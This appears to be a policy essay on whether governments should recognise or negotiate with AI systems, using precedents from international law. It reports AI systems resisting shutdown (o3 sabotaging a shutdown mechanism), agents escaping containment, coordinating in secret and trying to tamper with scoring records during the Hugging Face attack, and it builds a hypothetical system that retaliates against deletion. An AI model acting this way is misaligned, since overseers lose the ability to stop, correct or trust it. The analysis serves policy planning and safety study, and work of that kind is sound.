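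International lawyers have long disagreed about whether an entity needs recognition to be a state. According to the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets certain factual criteria, and recognition only acknowledges that it exists. The best-known criteria, from the 1933 Montevideo Convention among states of the Americas, are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under the convention, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states. According to the constitutive theory, recognition makes an entity a state in international law, so an entity that no state recognizes is not one, however well it governs.

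Both theories have well-known difficulties. If recognition creates states, then a territory that half the world recognizes seems to be both a state and not a state, and it is unclear how many states would have to recognize it. The declaratory theory avoids this problem, and most international lawyers prefer it, but it does not explain why unrecognized governments struggle to join international organizations, borrow money or bring legal claims. Governments also grant and withhold recognition for political reasons that have little to do with the criteria for statehood.

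An AI system would fail the Montevideo test for statehood because it has no population or territory. But states have given more limited kinds of standing to insurgents and international organizations, and the two theories of recognition are still useful for thinking about these. Whether an AI system is a strategic actor depends on what it can do, as in the declaratory theory, and a government that denied this fact would plan badly. Whether it can own money or be party to a binding agreement is closer to what the constitutive theory describes, because however capable it was, it would not have those powers until states or their courts accepted that it did.

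Governments could also abuse this kind of recognition. A state that secretly directed an AI system might be the first to declare it independent, to escape blame for the system's actions. Other governments would have reason to treat such a declaration as evidence about the state making it rather than about the system.

### When denied recognition causes conflict

Another group of scholars uses "recognition" for something closer to respect. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), the German philosopher Axel Honneth argued that people need others to care for them, to respect them as holders of equal rights and to value what they contribute. When others deny them this, they feel injured, which can drive them to protest or revolt even if they have little to gain materially.

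Erik Ringmar applied a similar idea to states in *Identity, Interest and Action* (1996), a study of why Sweden entered the Thirty Years War in 1630. He argued that calculations of interest explain the decision poorly and that Sweden's leaders fought to make other powers accept the country as the kind of state they believed it to be. Thomas Lindemann argued more generally in *Causes of War* (2010) that refusing to acknowledge how a state sees itself can contribute to war. Wendt argued in 2003 that struggles for recognition between individuals and between states would eventually produce a world state.

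In all these accounts, a party has an image of itself, needs others to confirm it, and is hurt when they refuse. With states, the hurt fairly clearly comes from leaders and citizens, who feel humiliated on their country's behalf, but an AI system has no citizens. *Beware of organicism* (Neumann, 2004) discusses the idea that a state's self is a kind of narrative. A language model can produce a narrative about itself, but it can also produce one for almost any character a user asks for, so the text alone is poor evidence that the system cares whether anyone believes it.

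In its original form, the mechanism needs a party that cares about status, but something similar could happen without one. An AI system might want standing for practical reasons, such as keeping an account open or stopping engineers from deleting its copies. It might also have learned from human writing to respond to insults as people do. Or people who sympathize with the system, as the colonel did with the robot, might take offense on its behalf. These possibilities are speculative, but they call for different responses. If the system wants standing only for its practical benefits, it should accept the same benefits without a title, and a respectful letter from a foreign minister would achieve nothing. If it rejects the benefits and insists on the title, the theory of recognition would start to look relevant.

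### Which AI system would a state be dealing with?

Wendt's first property of a rational actor is a single identity that lasts over time, and Erskine requires much the same of institutions. States are usually easy to identify because they have borders, capitals and official representatives, but it is often unclear where one AI system ends and another begins. A government might be dealing with a set of model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds), one running copy with its own instructions and memory, or a group of copies working together.

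Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to tell how many AI actors were involved in an incident and who was responsible. An AI assistant offers to speed up a user's home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

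They distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification means tracing an AI system's action to a human principal, as Australia could do once OpenAI had written to it. "Thick" identification means picking out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. This matters if a government wants to influence the agent directly, because penalizing the wrong unit will not change the agent's behavior. The right way to count agents depends on how their goals are connected, which they illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, they will act as one, and Anna may even confess to protect Betty.

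The same reasoning applies to the port. If the government treats the weights as its adversary, it will include copies unconnected to the cranes, since thousands of businesses may be running the same weights to answer customer emails. Deleting only the copy that altered the records will achieve little if twenty others have the same goal. The group of copies is a more promising candidate, but it may include models from different companies, and its membership may change every few minutes. Replacing the members does not by itself end a group agent, as Wendt argued about states. Investigators will have more trouble discovering which copies share a goal, since two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

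Some experimental evidence bears on whether models treat other copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This could mean that the survival of other copies matters to them, but they could also be reacting to a more dramatic prompt, so the result is weak evidence for where to draw the boundary of a single AI actor.

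Even a group with a shared goal may not be a group agent. List points out that workers on strike act together without forming a new agent, because each worker still makes their own decisions. Hundreds of agents attacking one website might be like the strikers, or more like a company, with some agents setting the plan and others carrying it out. Pettit (2023) counts an authorized voice and a capacity for commitment among the elements of group agency. An official negotiating with the agents at the port would need them to have both. Otherwise, one copy could sincerely promise to release the cranes while another that had never seen the message kept locking them.

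Arbel and colleagues propose solving the problem with a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation". Identifiable people would own it, AI systems would run it, and it could act only by using a secure digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share the certificate only with others that had the same goals, because those with different goals might waste or steal the corporation's money and computing power. Over time, the corporation's boundary should come to match that of a coherent agent.

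An uncontrolled AI system would have no registered owner and no obligation to join such a scheme, but officials could still use its idea of identifying a party by what it controls. Before taking a message seriously, the port's government could ask the sender to restart a particular crane at a set minute. If the crane moves, the sender can control at least that crane, although the test would not show how many other copies can do the same.

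## How have states dealt with insurgents, companies and other non-state actors?

Governments used to ask rebel armies to show what they controlled before giving them any legal standing. An official who asks an unknown sender to restart a crane is applying a similar test. States have also dealt with trading companies that ruled territory, international organizations and pirates, and in each case they developed rules or habits that a government might borrow for an AI system. However, all of these parties consisted of people, and some of the rules depend on that.

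### Insurgents and the law of belligerency

Before 1949, the international law of war generally applied only between states. In *Whither Recognition of Belligerency?* (Lieber Institute, 2020), Rob McLaughlin, a professor of military law, describes three levels of conflict inside a state. Rebellion was simply a crime under the state's own law. Insurgency was a political label with a few legal effects. The third level was belligerency. If outside states recognized the rebels as belligerents, both sides acquired the rights and duties of parties to a war. The rebels could then blockade ports, and their captured soldiers became prisoners of war instead of traitors. Outside states became neutral and had to accept lawful blockades by either side.

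British government lawyers summarized the conditions in 1957. The conflict had to be general, not merely local. The rebels had to occupy and administer a substantial part of the country and fight by the rules of war under a responsible authority. Circumstances also had to make it necessary for outside states to define their attitude to the conflict. This last condition concerns outside states more than the rebels, and it explains much of what Britain did in the American Civil War.

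After southern states seceded and their forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, the US government maintained that this was an internal police matter. President Lincoln could have kept to that position by closing the southern ports under American law. Instead he blockaded them, which only a party to a war may do under international law. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, authorized privateers, private ships licensed to capture enemy vessels. *Traditions of Belligerent Recognition* (Halabi, 2012) notes that Britain bought three-quarters of its cotton from the South. British ships were therefore bound to meet both sides at sea, and British officials had to decide whether a Confederate privateer was a lawful combatant or a pirate.

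Britain declared itself neutral on 13 May, three days after the American envoy formally notified it of the blockade. The Spectator's *The Neutrality Proclamation* prints the full text, which refers to "certain States styling themselves the Confederate States of America" and so avoids accepting the Confederacy as a state. But the proclamation also forbids British subjects to enlist with "either of the said contending parties", to arm ships for them or to break their lawful blockades, and so applies the same rules to the rebels as to the government they were fighting. Rules for British ports that took effect in February 1862, reprinted in the New Zealand Gazette's *Neutrality Proclamation Text*, openly called each side a "belligerent".

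Americans protested that Britain's declaration was hasty, that the conditions for it did not exist, and that it amounted to a hostile act. British lawyers replied, with good reason, that Lincoln's own blockade had already treated the conflict as a war. A government can evidently give its enemy legal status by accident, through the measures it takes against that enemy. Britain's cabinet later discussed recognizing the Confederacy as an independent country, but Britain never did so.

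Lawyers disagreed about whether outside states were free to withhold recognition. Lauterpacht (1944), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, argued that existing states must recognize a community that meets the conditions of statehood, and his 1947 book extended the argument to belligerents. *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's Recognition in International Law*, a reply to the book, argued that new states have no right to recognition and other states have no duty to grant it.

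State practice has favored the critic. In the Spanish Civil War, General Franco's first demand of other governments was belligerent status, and in McLaughlin's words they "twisted themselves in legal knots" to avoid granting it. France avoided granting it in Algeria, where it would have made captured fighters prisoners of war. Britain withheld it from the Chinese Communists, partly because British merchant ships would have had to respect their blockades. These efforts show that governments had come to see too many drawbacks in granting the status, though they may also show, as McLaughlin argues, that the doctrine is still alive.

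### Duties without status

Common Article 3, which appears in all four 1949 Geneva Conventions, avoids this problem because it applies whenever an internal armed conflict exists, even if no government has recognized a belligerent. It requires each side to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, including captured and wounded opponents, and forbids murder, torture and hostage-taking. According to Crimes of War, a website on the laws of armed conflict, the fighting need only be intense, organized and protracted enough to go beyond temporary disturbances.

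Many governments feared that such rules would give their own rebels legitimacy. The article therefore ends by providing that its application "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict". A government can still prosecute a captured rebel for taking up arms, even if the rebel obeyed every humanitarian rule.

Rebel groups did not sign the conventions, and lawyers still disagree about why the article binds them. Some groups have had a practical reason to comply anyway. *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* (2020) argues that, since the Cold War, groups that spare civilians have used humanitarian law to appeal to Western governments for diplomatic support.

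### The agreement with the Taliban

By 2020, the United States had been fighting the Taliban for more than 18 years and wanted to withdraw from Afghanistan. The group held territory and could attack the departing troops, so American diplomats negotiated with it directly. Before signing an agreement, they asked the Taliban to reduce violence across the country for a week from 22 February as a test. A US general said he was satisfied that the Taliban had made a good-faith effort, and the two sides signed on 29 February.

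In the UN Security Council document *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020), the United States agreed to withdraw all its forces within fourteen months and work towards the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners. The Taliban agreed to prevent al-Qaida and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States, but only in areas the Taliban controlled.

The agreement uses the Taliban's own name for their government, the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, and immediately adds, "which is not recognized by the United States as a state". Dawn's *US, Taliban pledged to accommodate each other* counted 16 references to the emirate, each with this disclaimer. The disclaimer withheld legal recognition, but other terms treated the Taliban much like a government. For example, the Taliban promised not to give visas or passports to people who threatened the United States, and normally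 only governments issue passports.

The recognized Afghan government had not signed the agreement. Saeedi (2020) reported that President Ashraf Ghani said his government was not bound to free the 5,000 prisoners. His objection was reasonable, since the Americans had promised a release that needed his cooperation. The United States issued a separate declaration with his government, which Business Recorder quotes as describing the Afghan republic as a recognized sovereign state. Eighteen months later the Taliban took Kabul. The careful wording had protected the American legal position but did little for the government whose status it was meant to preserve.

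### Which rebels other states accept

Most movements that want their own state do not have one. E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics* describes existing states as the gatekeepers to statehood. It counts 131 new states since 1945, many of them former colonies, and 55 active secessionist movements in 2011.

The political scientist Bridget Coggins has studied how states decide which new states to admit. Coggins (2011), in *Friends in High Places*, objects that earlier explanations looked only at conditions inside the country, although an aspiring state also needs other states to accept it. Her later book uses data on independence movements between 1931 and 2000 and case studies from the former Yugoslavia and Soviet Union. According to a review by the USC US-China Institute, its core argument is that declaring a state and behaving like one are not enough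 without recognition from others. Domestic law seldom offers a way around this requirement. Coggins (2017), in *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, notes that constitutions that allow independence require strong popular support. Ukraine's, for instance, requires a nationwide referendum for any change to the country's territory.

Outside governments can recognize rebels quickly when it serves their interests, as they did in Libya. On 10 March 2011, France recognized a rebel council that had been virtually unknown weeks earlier and did not control the whole country. The Dutch prime minister called this "crazy". John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, noted that lawyers generally consider it illegal interference to recognize rebels while a government still functions. Italy, Britain, the United States and others nevertheless followed, and some made contracts with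 the council over oil and frozen Libyan assets. When the United Nations accepted the council's delegation in September, seventeen states voted against and fifteen abstained. Halabi argues that such decisions combine self-interest with some concern for international order, and the oil contracts are strong evidence of self-interest.

Rebels also differ in how hard they seek foreign contacts. Huang (2016), in *Rebel Diplomacy in Civil War*, finds that the groups most likely to conduct diplomacy are those that want to secede and those that need political support at home, because foreign acceptance impresses their own people. Negotiating can win rebels a share of political power. *Conflict Negotiations and Rebel Leader Selection* cites a count in which about 80% of the civil wars settled between 1945 and 1998 ended with an explicit division of political authority. That figure covers only wars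 that ended in a settlement, so it overstates what a typical rebel group can expect.

### Companies that ruled and companies that receive ambassadors

In the early modern period a voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months, so European governments could not supervise their merchants there and delegated authority to them instead. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, describe "company-states", trading firms run for profit whose charters let them wage war, make peace and govern. England's East India Company could raise its own forces from 1661, make peace with non-Christian rulers and, from 1677, mint money.

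The East India Company conquered Bengal in 1757, and eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there, which gave it an income that did not depend on London. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), which draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's managers and shareholders, argues that the directors then increasingly claimed their powers as the company's own right. They had previously described them as a privilege from the Crown and Parliament. Wars encouraged the change, because every peace negotiation forced the company to state what it owned and on whose authority. The evidence for this is indirect, since it is based on how often the directors discussed their "rights", but the company's public statements are consistent with it. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the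 company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country", and did not mention any delegation from the Crown or Parliament.

Parliament objected, and was able to act when the company ran out of money. In exchange for a £1.5 million bailout, the government demanded a say in who ran Bengal. The directors replied that they would rather go without the money, and the two sides compromised in 1773. In 1782, Parliament wanted Warren Hastings, the governor-general, removed. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, after his forces had gained ground in a war. A further act in 1784 placed the company under a government board, but control from London remained weak. The British government did not take over the administration of India until 1858, almost a century after the company had begun to tax Bengal.

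Some governments have begun to send diplomats to technology firms, although these firms have no armies and no charters to govern. Denmark appointed the first technology ambassador in 2017. Its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, said that companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* says that its staff in Silicon Valley raise issues and build relationships with companies "like any embassy". *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026) also mentions two commercial motives, attracting investment and helping Danish firms abroad.

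The companies remain subject to the law of the countries where they operate, even when a state gives its envoy to them the title of ambassador, and Denmark can talk to Google without treating it as a state. More than 30 countries now attend an annual retreat for such envoys, and Australia and Denmark jointly lead their network. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal still arrived in a public mailbox.

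### How the United Nations became a legal person

In 1948, after attacks on its staff, including the murder of its mediator in Jerusalem, the United Nations asked whether it could claim compensation from a state. Its Charter did not settle the question. The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) reasoned that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, and that their nature "depends upon the needs of the community".

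The International Court of Justice then considered that the member states had given the organization its own organs and tasks, promised to assist it, and made treaties with it. The court concluded that these arrangements made sense only if the organization was an international person, able to hold rights and duties and to bring claims. It was still not a state, and it had only the rights that its purposes and functions required. These included the right to bring claims, because the organization could not do its work if fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together to bring each claim.

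The judges agreed unanimously that the organization could claim for damage to itself, but split eleven to four on whether it could also claim on behalf of the injured person, according to the International Court of Justice summary. The court also held that the organization's legal personality was objective, so even states outside the United Nations had to accept it. The organization had no territory, and this considerable power came entirely from what states had asked it to do.

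### Pirates, the enemies of all

Lawyers have long called pirates the enemies of all mankind. Under the modern law of the sea, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try the people aboard in its own courts, even if neither they nor their victims have any connection to that state. The state does not first have to establish which country is responsible for them.

States have always had difficulty deciding who counts as a pirate. Rebels who attacked only their own government's ships looked much like pirates from a distance. McLaughlin explains that a third state could treat these rebels as insurgents, and then had no obligation to prosecute them or hand them back. The issue arose again in 1961, when opponents of Portugal's dictatorship seized the passenger ship *Santa Maria*. People can also negotiate with outlaws, as shipowners did when they paid Somali pirates ransoms to free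 captured crews.

### Comparing these parties with an AI system

In the company case from the port, the government is dealing with an actual company and needs no analogy, so technology ambassadors and a call to the chief executive are the right tools. The comparison is difficult to make for a system that nobody controls.

| Feature | Insurgents | Companies | AI system without a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
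| Territory | Often hold and administer some | Usually only offices and property | None; it runs on other people's machines |
| Leaders | People a state can arrest or talk to | Directors and executives | Perhaps a copy that answers messages |
| Members with interests | Fighters and supporters | Shareholders and staff | No clear equivalent |
| Hosts | Some need a foreign refuge | Need a country of registration | Needs computing and power in some country |
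| Keeping promises | Depends on command over fighters | Courts can enforce contracts | Depends on the conduct of every copy |
| Copying | People cannot be duplicated | New branches need people and money | Possibly fast, where it can obtain computing |

The lack of territory is enough to rule out belligerent status. It also makes the position of an uncontrolled AI system running in a foreign data center more like al-Qaida's than the Taliban's, since others control the place it operates from. In the Taliban agreement, the United States obtained promises from the Taliban, which could deny al-Qaida a refuge, rather than from al-Qaida itself. Governments could seek similar commitments from the states and companies that own the servers, which would not require the AI system to understand or keep an agreement. The weakness of this approach is that copies of the system may be in many countries at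 once.

Capture would achieve less against an AI system than it does against an insurgency. Pakistan held Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's deputy leader, for eight years before releasing him in 2018, and he later signed the agreement in Doha. The 5,000 prisoners had value in the negotiations because the Taliban wanted those particular people back. A government that seizes a server may have a copy of an AI system that still runs elsewhere, which would give it little leverage unless the server also holds something unique, such as the only key to the system's money.

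Unlike an insurgent group, an AI system has no members. Much of the law of armed conflict exists to protect people, including captured fighters, and it is hard to say whom prisoner-of-war status would protect if the prisoner were software. Huang's finding also fits poorly, since an AI system has no population at home to impress with foreign recognition. It could still seek foreign contacts for money or computing, but the rebel data cannot show how likely that is.

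Promises are harder to check when a party can copy itself. A week of reduced violence in Afghanistan was informative because violence could fall across the country only if many commanders obeyed. A quiet week from an AI system would show that its active copies were complying or had other things to do. It would provide no information about dormant or future copies, so the test would still be useful, but as weaker evidence that the system would keep its promises.

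The East India Company is a useful precedent for how an AI system might escape its principal's control. The company acted too far away for close supervision, earned its own income and negotiated in its own name, and over time its directors stopped describing its powers as delegated. An AI agent can act too quickly for close supervision, and it may also earn money and make agreements. But Parliament could question the company's directors in London, and Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the company, was eventually tried over seven years after he returned to Britain. Parliament also gained its power over the company through a financial crisis. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its need for computing power, which a government would do better to control before a crisis forces it to.

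The United Nations opinion offers little support for treating an AI system as a legal person merely because it is useful. The court reasoned from functions that states had deliberately entrusted to the organization. That reasoning would not readily cover an agent that came to run a payment network several countries relied on without being assigned that task. If states did give an AI system an official task, they could also give it the limited legal powers the task required. This would create a new legal person, which the opinion does not oblige them to do.

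The law of piracy looks like the closest match for AI systems that no one controls, because it allows states to act against a party that has no principal and no standing. But the existing rules do not cover such systems. They apply to people aboard ships on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, whereas every server on land is within some state's territory. Governments would need a new treaty to let one another act within their territory. They would also have to establish that no state was directing the system, much as British officials had to distinguish privateers from pirates in 1861.

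The practice of dealing with a party while denying it status carries over most easily to AI systems. Common Article 3 and the Taliban agreement both do this in a single clause. Such a clause works whether the other side is a person, an organization or a program, because it only records the position of the state that writes it. The port's official could put one at the top of every message to the agent. Lincoln's blockade suggests that the state should also watch what the rest of its government does, because the disclaimer would be hard to believe if a finance ministry opened an account in the agent's own name.

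## What would lead states to treat an AI system as a strategic actor?

A government can deal with a party while denying it any status, but it first has to decide that there is a party to deal with. Theories of agency and the history of insurgents and trading companies suggest five conditions that bear on this decision:

- no principal can stop the system
- it can keep itself running
- it adapts to what governments do
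- it can impose serious costs or offer real benefits
- it is coherent enough for one copy's promises to bind the other copies

This list is an inference, and so is any matching of these conditions to particular responses. No government, court or treaty has adopted either.

### What a government could observe

If somebody can stop the system, the obvious move is to call them, as Australia called OpenAI. A government could conclude that nobody can stop it if the activity continues elsewhere after the developer has ended the system's runs and cancelled its access. An escape from a test is much weaker evidence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, but a company may still be able to shut down an agent that has got out. Someone who could stop an attack is of little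 use to the victim until they act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on OpenAI's systems, yet Hugging Face had to defend itself against them for about two days.

A system that depends on one prepaid account will stop when the money runs out, so a government may be able to wait. Waiting will not work if the system can fund itself or copy itself. Signs of this would include server payments that continue after the owner has died, and new copies that appear after engineers delete the old ones. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which profiles an uncontrolled AI agent as a new kind of security threat, cites a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues. They found that leading models could do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves but were not yet a credible threat, and expected that the full ability could emerge within a few model generations. Developers have released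 several new models since, so a government should not rely on that result.

A strategic actor adapts to what others do, whereas a storm may do more damage but does not respond to sea walls. Officials could test for adaptation by changing something and watching what happens. If the fictional port resets its passwords on randomly chosen nights, and the intruder's tactics change more often after those nights than after others, the intruder is probably responding to the resets.

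A system may also adapt to an opponent it has misunderstood. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned about the Hugging Face attack during six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had impossible tasks. They believed that the scoring program would check their records for cheating, and at least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. OpenAI had not set up any such check. To predict what a system will do, a government therefore needs to know what the system believes its opponents are doing, even if that belief is wrong.

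A system that can only deface websites does not need a minister's attention, even if it adapts well. The best evidence of serious power is damage already done or access that the system can demonstrate, since a threatening message is easy to send. The ability to offer something states want also counts. The Taliban could deny al-Qaida a refuge, and an AI system might be able to reveal dangerous software flaws or run a service that hospitals depend on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes a common argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. If so, a system could gain this kind of leverage without intending to threaten anyone.

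Coherence is the hardest condition to check. Arbel and colleagues point out that someone copying an agent may copy only its weights, or its instructions too, or its entire conversation so far. If two copies then develop differently, it is unclear which is the original, and so which must keep a promise made before the copying. A government could check whether copies that never saw its messages still keep an agreement that another copy made, particularly when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

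The Hugging Face attack provides the best evidence so far on coherence. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received tasks that traced back to it. The agents developed shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own test, to gain information for the group. But the signals did not always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict instead of cooperating. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to use AI agents to read the records, and those agents were often unreliable.

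Restraint also varied between agents. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. Its restraint is a small sign of the ability to weigh reasons, which Erskine requires of a moral agent. It would not have reassured Hugging Face much, since that agent could not commit the other 700 to the same restraint.

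### Which conditions justify which response

If a system adapts and can do serious harm, that is enough to justify planning against it. The port can change its defences and prepare for the intruder's response without knowing who controls the intruder or whether its copies keep promises. If a principal is found, most of the planning should shift to the principal, who can call the system off. Until then, even if that is only a few days, the port is in practice facing a strategic actor.

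Negotiating with an AI system makes little sense for a state if the person or organization the system acts for could settle the matter instead. The system must also adapt to what others do, or an offer can't influence it, and it must have something the state wants, even if that is only an end to the damage it is causing. It must be coherent enough to keep the particular promise it makes. A copy that controls one crane in a port can trade away that crane, whatever the other copies do. But a promise never to enter the port again would have to bind every copy, including future ones, and would be worth little if the system might run out of money next week.

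A state could still refuse standing to an AI system that met all five conditions. States confer standing for their own reasons, as they did with the Confederate rebels and the United Nations. They might have such a reason if several countries depended on an AI system and their courts needed a defendant that could own and lose money. A state could also grant standing to a system that did not meet all five conditions. For example, a legislature could let a harmless, well-supervised AI system hold a bank account because this was convenient, even though nobody would have to plan around the system.

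### The 2026 incidents and a harder case

None of the 2026 incidents would have justified negotiating with an agent, since each known developer was available to talk to. For a harder case, suppose a small firm used an AI system to buy and resell spare computing capacity, and the firm went bankrupt a year ago. The system still runs in four countries and pays its bills by selling software repairs under false company names. It has also gained access to one country's electricity substations. Whenever that country's energy ministry persuades a cloud provider to delete some of the system's copies, a substation shuts down within hours. No substation shuts down while the ministry pauses these deletions.

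The ministry then receives a message offering a list of the flaws the system has used in exchange for leaving forty servers alone. It agrees to a three-day trial. Copies in three of the countries keep to the terms, but on the second day a copy in the fourth shuts down another substation without explanation.

| Condition | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Invented substation case |
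|---|---|---|---|
| No principal can stop it | Not met; OpenAI was running the agent | Not met, although the attack lasted for days | Apparently met, unless someone has secretly taken over the system |
| It keeps itself running | No sign of this | Not met; the agents used some hijacked outside computing but relied on OpenAI's | Met |
| It adapts | Slightly; it tried another site when the first attempt failed | Met, towards the scoring program and the company's defences | Met, if the timing of the outages is no coincidence |
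| It can do serious harm or offer benefits | Little harm | Serious for one company | Serious for a whole country |
| One copy's promises bind the rest | Nobody tested this | Partly; shared rules sometimes failed | Partly; one copy broke the terms |

In the Medicare case, planning against the agent would have added little to fixing the portal. Hugging Face, by contrast, briefly faced an adaptive opponent. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in once others had shown it was possible, so the company's defenders faced hundreds of intruders that were sharing what they had learned. Activity dropped on 12 July after many of the runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. Although the agents could organize themselves, they could not stop their runs from ending or continue afterward.

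The energy ministry clearly should plan against the system. It could also make small exchanges that do not require trust, such as one useful flaw for one more day without deletions. It should not accept a lasting promise, because the fourth-country copy has shown that whichever copy sends the messages does not control all the others. The ministry would have no reason to grant the system any standing, and the forty servers would still belong to the cloud providers.

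### Accident, malware, crime, weapon or hostile actor

Ministers in that country would disagree about what to call these events, and each description would put a different part of the government in charge. We infer from the usual duties of the agencies named here that they are likely to gain.

| Description | What it implies | Who gains influence | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A company's product has failed | Regulators and safety agencies | A deliberate attack continues |
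| Malware | A harmful program is spreading | The cyber security agency | Defenders expect fixed behavior and meet new tactics |
| Crime | People have broken the law | Police and prosecutors | Investigators look for a culprit who may not exist |
| Another state's weapon | A foreign government gave the order | Intelligence services, diplomats and armed forces | The country retaliates against an innocent state |
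| Hostile actor | The system is pursuing its own aims | The leader's office, armed forces and anyone who holds emergency powers | A guilty company or state escapes blame |

These descriptions can overlap. The firm's former directors may have broken the law by abandoning the system, and the system may also be adapting to the ministry.

Securitization theory, developed by the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, helps explain how one description prevails. A leader presents an issue as an immediate threat to the survival of something people value. If the relevant audience accepts this, the leader can legitimately use emergency measures, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares the declaration to placing a bet or making a promise, because saying the words is itself the act. By calling something a security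 problem, a leader claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver warns that those in power can always try to securitize an issue to gain control of it.

After the outages, the prime minister might tell parliament that a hostile AI system threatened the country's survival, and ask for powers to seize data centers and cut internet links. If parliament and the public agreed, this description would prevail even while the ministry's engineers were still unsure. The theory does not show whether the prime minister is right. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that convincing people that something threatens a state's survival does not mean that it does.

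Their own study analyzed 25 statements on AI from US government bodies, technical organizations and news media. Some government documents used the language of threats, with a clear adversary and a need for exceptional measures. Others used the language of risk, which favors precautions and ordinary regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, while a 2024 State Department statement used neither. The choice seemed to depend on each body's structure and mandate. The sample is small, covers one country and predates the 2026 break-ins, so the study does not prove that agencies choose descriptions that give them more power. But its findings fit what happened in 2026, when the director of the FBI talked about people with criminal intent and the European Commission asked how companies tested their models.

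Calling an AI system a hostile actor is politically easier than blaming a government or a company, because the system will probably not contest the accusation. A foreign government accused of an attack will deny it, and a company accused of negligence will hire lawyers. An AI system has no embassy to object on its behalf, and a developer or state that was really responsible might be glad to let the accusation stand. Most of the opposition would come from businesses that stood to lose their servers. Legislators therefore have reason to demand more evidence for this accusation than for the others.

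A state can prepare for an adaptive opponent without any such declaration. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor managing AI risks through conventional policy because they think it allows more sustainable and cooperative responses than identifying threats does. The energy ministry could install manual switches and rehearse outages under its ordinary powers, without any statement from the prime minister about survival.

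### The case against treating AI systems as actors

Pope Leo XIV told a Vatican meeting on AI on 30 October 2026 that machines are "tools, not persons", according to the English text in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". In the substation case, households that lost power might have claims against the firm's former directors, or against cloud providers that accepted payments from false companies. Those defendants would benefit if people blamed only the system.

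The law currently supports the Pope's position. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has addressed the question, it treats AI systems as objects, not holders of rights and duties. When an object causes harm, modern law either traces responsibility to a person or treats the event as an "act of god", for which nobody is liable. A company whose escaped agent had caused damage would prefer the second outcome, and an official declaration that the agent had acted alone would help its case.

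Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, is more worried about control. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AI systems have no feelings or underlying motivations, and that training them to think they might have rights would make them much harder to contain. He mainly criticizes Anthropic, which has told its model Claude that Claude's moral status is uncertain. If a company trains a model on such ideas, he argues, the model's expressions of uncertainty are not evidence of an inner life. The same caution should apply when an AI system tells a foreign ministry that it has suffered an injustice.

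Treating a system as an actor could also give it legitimacy. Many governments feared that humanitarian rules would do the same for rebels. Official attention could attract human sympathizers willing to host copies of the system or run errands for it. It could also lead people to attribute human motives to the system, such as pride or a desire for revenge, and so predict its behavior badly.

These are strong arguments against granting AI systems standing, but much weaker arguments against planning for how they might act. Suleyman writes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were able to "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice". A defender who took that description seriously would have to plan for what the agents might do next, whether or not they feel anything.

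### The cost of ignoring an adaptive opponent

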